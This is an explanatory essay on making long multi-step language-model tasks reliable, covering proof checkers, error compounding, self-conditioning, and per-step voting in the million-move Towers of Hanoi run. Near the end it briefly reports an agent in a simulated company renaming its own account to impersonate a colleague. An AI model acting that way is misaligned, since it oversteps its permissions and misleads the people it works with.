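Proof checkers come closest to the trusted voter that the theorems assume. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a user states a theorem formally and supplies a proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against fixed logical rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the language model that wrote it can be unreliable. Engineers can examine a small program much more thoroughly than a large one, which is also why designers of redundant machines keep the final voter simple.

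Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. With such a verifier, the success rate equals coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being a valid proof, 500 attempts succeed 99 per cent of the time. If the verifier instead passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, the same 500 attempts yield a right answer 17 per cent of the time.

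But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what the user meant. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who uses them to formalise a claim about ordinary subtraction can therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary numbers. They also could not prove that a − b + b always equals a, which is true for ordinary numbers. A statement can also contain assumptions that nothing satisfies, from which any conclusion follows.

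Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. The issues included trivially true statements, unprovable statements, and loopholes in the testing software. A wrong formal statement is a common-mode failure because every sample tries to prove the same wrong statement.

Some systems have a model translate each answer into a formal statement before trying to prove it. Each translation can introduce its own error, so the whole procedure is an imperfect verifier. In one such system, 84.5 per cent of the accepted answers were right, although all of them had formal proofs.

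A person can check the statement instead, and it is usually far shorter than the proof. Suppose one formal statement in ten is a mistranslation, a reviewer catches 95 per cent of those, and right and wrong statements are equally easy to prove. Then about one accepted theorem in 180 states something other than what the user meant, even if the kernel accepts only valid proofs.

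## Demonstrations of voting at every step of a long task

Each step of a long task starts from the result of the previous one, so a single mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question doesn't affect the next. This makes long tasks the closest match to von Neumann's circuits, in which gates read the outputs of earlier gates. A vote or a verifier at the end is little help if hardly any run gets that far without a mistake. Von Neumann's remedy was to restore the signal between operations. In 2025, researchers applied the same idea to a language model over more than a million steps.

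### How far a small error rate reaches

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing corrects mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length at which the probability of success falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p.

A task with an even chance of success can run for 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Improving from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the same gain would look small on an exam. An even chance of finishing a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per step.

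The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a run without errors picks one up with probability 0.03, and a run with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without repairs, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 0.25 probability of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60 per cent survive.

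The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. But some researchers have found that errors become more frequent after earlier errors, and others argue that errors cluster at a few decisive points.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They supplied a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though correctly adding to a wrong total counted as correct.

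To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Earlier errors probably lead to new ones because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text.

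Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the history also helped. The researchers tried voting at every turn with a Gemma model, but it helped only slightly. All the samples in a vote are generated from the same history, so a mistake that survives one vote can lead to errors in every sample in the next.

Evidence from agents on realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. Some edits are harder than others, so the first failure need not have caused the later ones. They also cite a comparison, with the model and task held fixed, in which an agent that had just departed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on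 the next call.

Differences in difficulty between problems also complicate the results of *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026). One company's coding agent solved 76.1 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three, whereas three independent attempts should have solved 98.6 per cent. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts, which stayed in the agent's context. But another agent, which started afresh each time, also fell far short of the independent prediction, solving 49.5 per cent within five attempts instead of 86.7 per cent. Yang attributes this second shortfall to some problems being harder than others, which could explain much of the first one too.

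A record of past errors can even be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 cases in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. When the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, agents recovered from it in 76.0 per cent of cases, compared with 47.5 per cent when the type was different. The histories in these cases contained a correction as well as a mistake, unlike those that Sinha and colleagues constructed.

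Deleting the record of an error is therefore not always the right remedy. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from histories with no surrounding environment. If an agent has damaged a file, removing the mistake from its context leaves the file damaged. The paper also cites an experiment in which very small models were most likely to repeat a failed step when it was deleted. A retry from a clean context is another sample for the same prompt, so it tends to return the model's most likely answer again.

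### Errors at a few decisive points

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that pⁿ is the wrong formula for long texts because most tokens are easy. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are hard, each with a 0.01 probability of being wrong, and the rest are never wrong, the answer is right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, the probability would be 0.004 per cent. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of hard tokens to grow more slowly than the text, and perhaps to stop growing.

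Their argument combines results from other studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark. One of those studies found that about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, but that finding doesn't show that errors occur mainly on those tokens.

Studies of agents support the idea of decisive points more directly. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a Claude model to find the first fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault came 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents usually didn't act on it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined computer tasks of more than 60 steps and found that slips in carrying out actions, such as clicking in the wrong place, caused only 19.1 per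 cent of failures. Most of the others came from misreading the situation, planning badly or misjudging when to stop.

Both patterns can occur in the same run, since a bad early decision can cause further errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, counts steps that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong earlier result. These steps, together with errors in remembering or updating the state of the analysis, made up 52 to 69 per cent of failures, depending on the model.

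### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests published earlier in 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution were reliable up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more disks.

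*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that asks a model for one move per call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. The prompt omits earlier replies, so a long record of mistakes cannot build up in the context.

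MAKER draws samples for each move until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability that it wins is therefore

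1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task of s steps, this must happen s times, so the probability of an error-free run is the same expression raised to the power s. With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps:

| Required lead, k | A step goes wrong | The whole task succeeds | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
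| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. A lead of 4 gives at least a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps, and a lead of 7 does the same for a trillion. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s log s, as the number of gates does in von Neumann's bundles.

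### The million-step run

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. They had measured several models' error rates on single moves and calculated that it would be the cheapest proprietary model for the whole task. It was wrong on the order of once in a thousand moves, so a lead of 3 votes was enough.

The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. In one wrong reply, the model treated a disk with another on top of it as free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. In coding terms, discarding such a reply turns a likely flip into an erasure, which the system can replace by drawing another sample.

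MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes settled most of them, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further vote.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally difficult. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. If the steps were equally difficult and the model made one error in a thousand, a sample of this size would contain about 0.01 double errors on average. But finding none is only weak evidence for the assumption, because it is also compatible with a double-error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or more than 300 steps in the full puzzle.

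The full run was a much better test, and it showed that some steps were harder than others. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. The researchers counted many more such steps when they kept long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess.

The hardest case was step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg. In two competing answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on that peg, number 14, for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers gave different positions after the move, one with disk 13 at the start of the list and the other with it at the end. MAKER counts two replies as the same only if both the move and the position match, so the wrong move's votes were split. If these three answers received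 all 18 votes, the right move had at most 10 and the wrong one at least 8, so a vote on moves alone would not have given the right move a lead of 3 at that point.

### Assembling an answer from different samples

Voting on each step avoids the limit that the all-wrong rate places on choosing among whole answers. It can combine the first step of one sample with the second step of another, so no single sample has to get every step right.

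If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, it will complete a 1,000-step task without a mistake 0.004 per cent of the time. It would take about 16,000 runs to have an even chance of getting at least one correct run, and a perfect verifier would then have to find it. Voting on each step until one answer leads by 3 votes succeeds on the whole task 99.9 per cent of the time and uses about as many model steps as three complete runs.

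Dividing the task into medium-sized pieces saves less than dividing it into single steps. Several samples must agree on every step in a piece for it to collect votes, which becomes unlikely as the piece gets longer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with p = 0.99 and the same lead, pieces of 100 steps require 2.7 times as much sampling as single steps, and pieces of 1,000 steps require about 23,000 times as much.

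Voting in the Hanoi run required at least three calls per move, more than three million in total, and each call repeated the rules and the strategy. The system can collect the votes for one move in parallel, but it must choose that move before requesting votes on the next. A single call for the whole solution would include the instructions only once, but with this model it would have had practically no chance of producing a correct one.

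### When the most common answer to a step is wrong

The main condition, which Meyerson and colleagues state informally, is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. If p is 0.4 at a single step and one wrong answer has the remaining probability of 0.6, the right answer wins 40 per cent of the time with a required lead of 1, 23 per cent with a lead of 3 and less than 2 per cent with a lead of 10. The chance of completing the whole task correctly cannot exceed the chance of getting that step right, even if the other million steps are perfect.

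A step where each vote is only slightly more likely than not to be right is also a problem, but more votes can solve it. At p = 0.55, a lead of 3 votes picks the right answer 65 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent requires a lead of 23. If the average error rate is measured on a random sample of steps, the sample can easily miss one such step in a million.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in a much shorter puzzle. Checkers Jumping starts with n red and n blue pieces at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them. The two colours must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt supplied a strategy and asked for one move at a time. The table gives the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved, at its low reasoning setting:

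| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One sample per move | Vote with a lead of 3 | Pushkin and Abbé's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The success of voting depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that the model usually got wrong. Voting solved every puzzle of 224 moves, none of 255 and almost every one of 288, whereas success would have fallen steadily with length if errors had accrued evenly. Different models had trouble with largely different positions, so a vote among several models might help.

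Most of the errors occurred when the model wrote down the new position and left a piece out of a long row of identical letters, or added one. Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline had no filter for malformed replies, whereas MAKER's filter rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the red and blue pieces would have caught many of these mistakes. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but they don't show how the complete MAKER system would have done.

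Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy was to look ahead. If the first samples for a move disagree, their system asks the model for eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made and counts the votes for the current move among the rest. This changes the prompt, which can change the most common answer. In the puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour, sequences that started at the hardest step got that step right half the time, while those that started two moves earlier always did. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) also found that looking ahead helped agents recover from early mistakes. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered.

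Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, and the method does it only if the first samples disagree. With 17 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2's samples so often agreed on a wrong move that the researchers raised the number of first samples to 70. The method then used about 21 times as many tokens as plain voting.

### Tasks without a supplied plan

The Hanoi run tested only whether a model can carry out a plan, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the two-rule strategy and divided the task into moves in advance. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but chose it because every step has a known right answer. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, argues that the more important question is whether systems built with language models can play such games, and that they have been able to for several generations of models.

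The puzzle also suits voting in two other ways. The current position and the previous move contain everything needed to choose the next move, so the system can discard the rest of the history. A program can also compare two moves exactly, which it can't do with most code or text. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on a set of short programming tasks and 0.5 on a test of function calls. The paper's system judges programs by running them instead.

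In a first attempt at a task without a supplied plan, Meyerson and colleagues had agents multiply numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the parts were small enough to solve. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role and enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. The agents had to find the decomposition themselves, but multiplication still has exact intermediate results and a single right answer.

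Many tasks have neither, and some mistakes happen before there are any steps to vote on. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A vote at any of those turns might well have been unanimous for waiting. In 56 of the 95 failed runs in their study, the failure came from a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again if someone had restored them to an earlier state, so voting on each later step would only have made them follow it more reliably.
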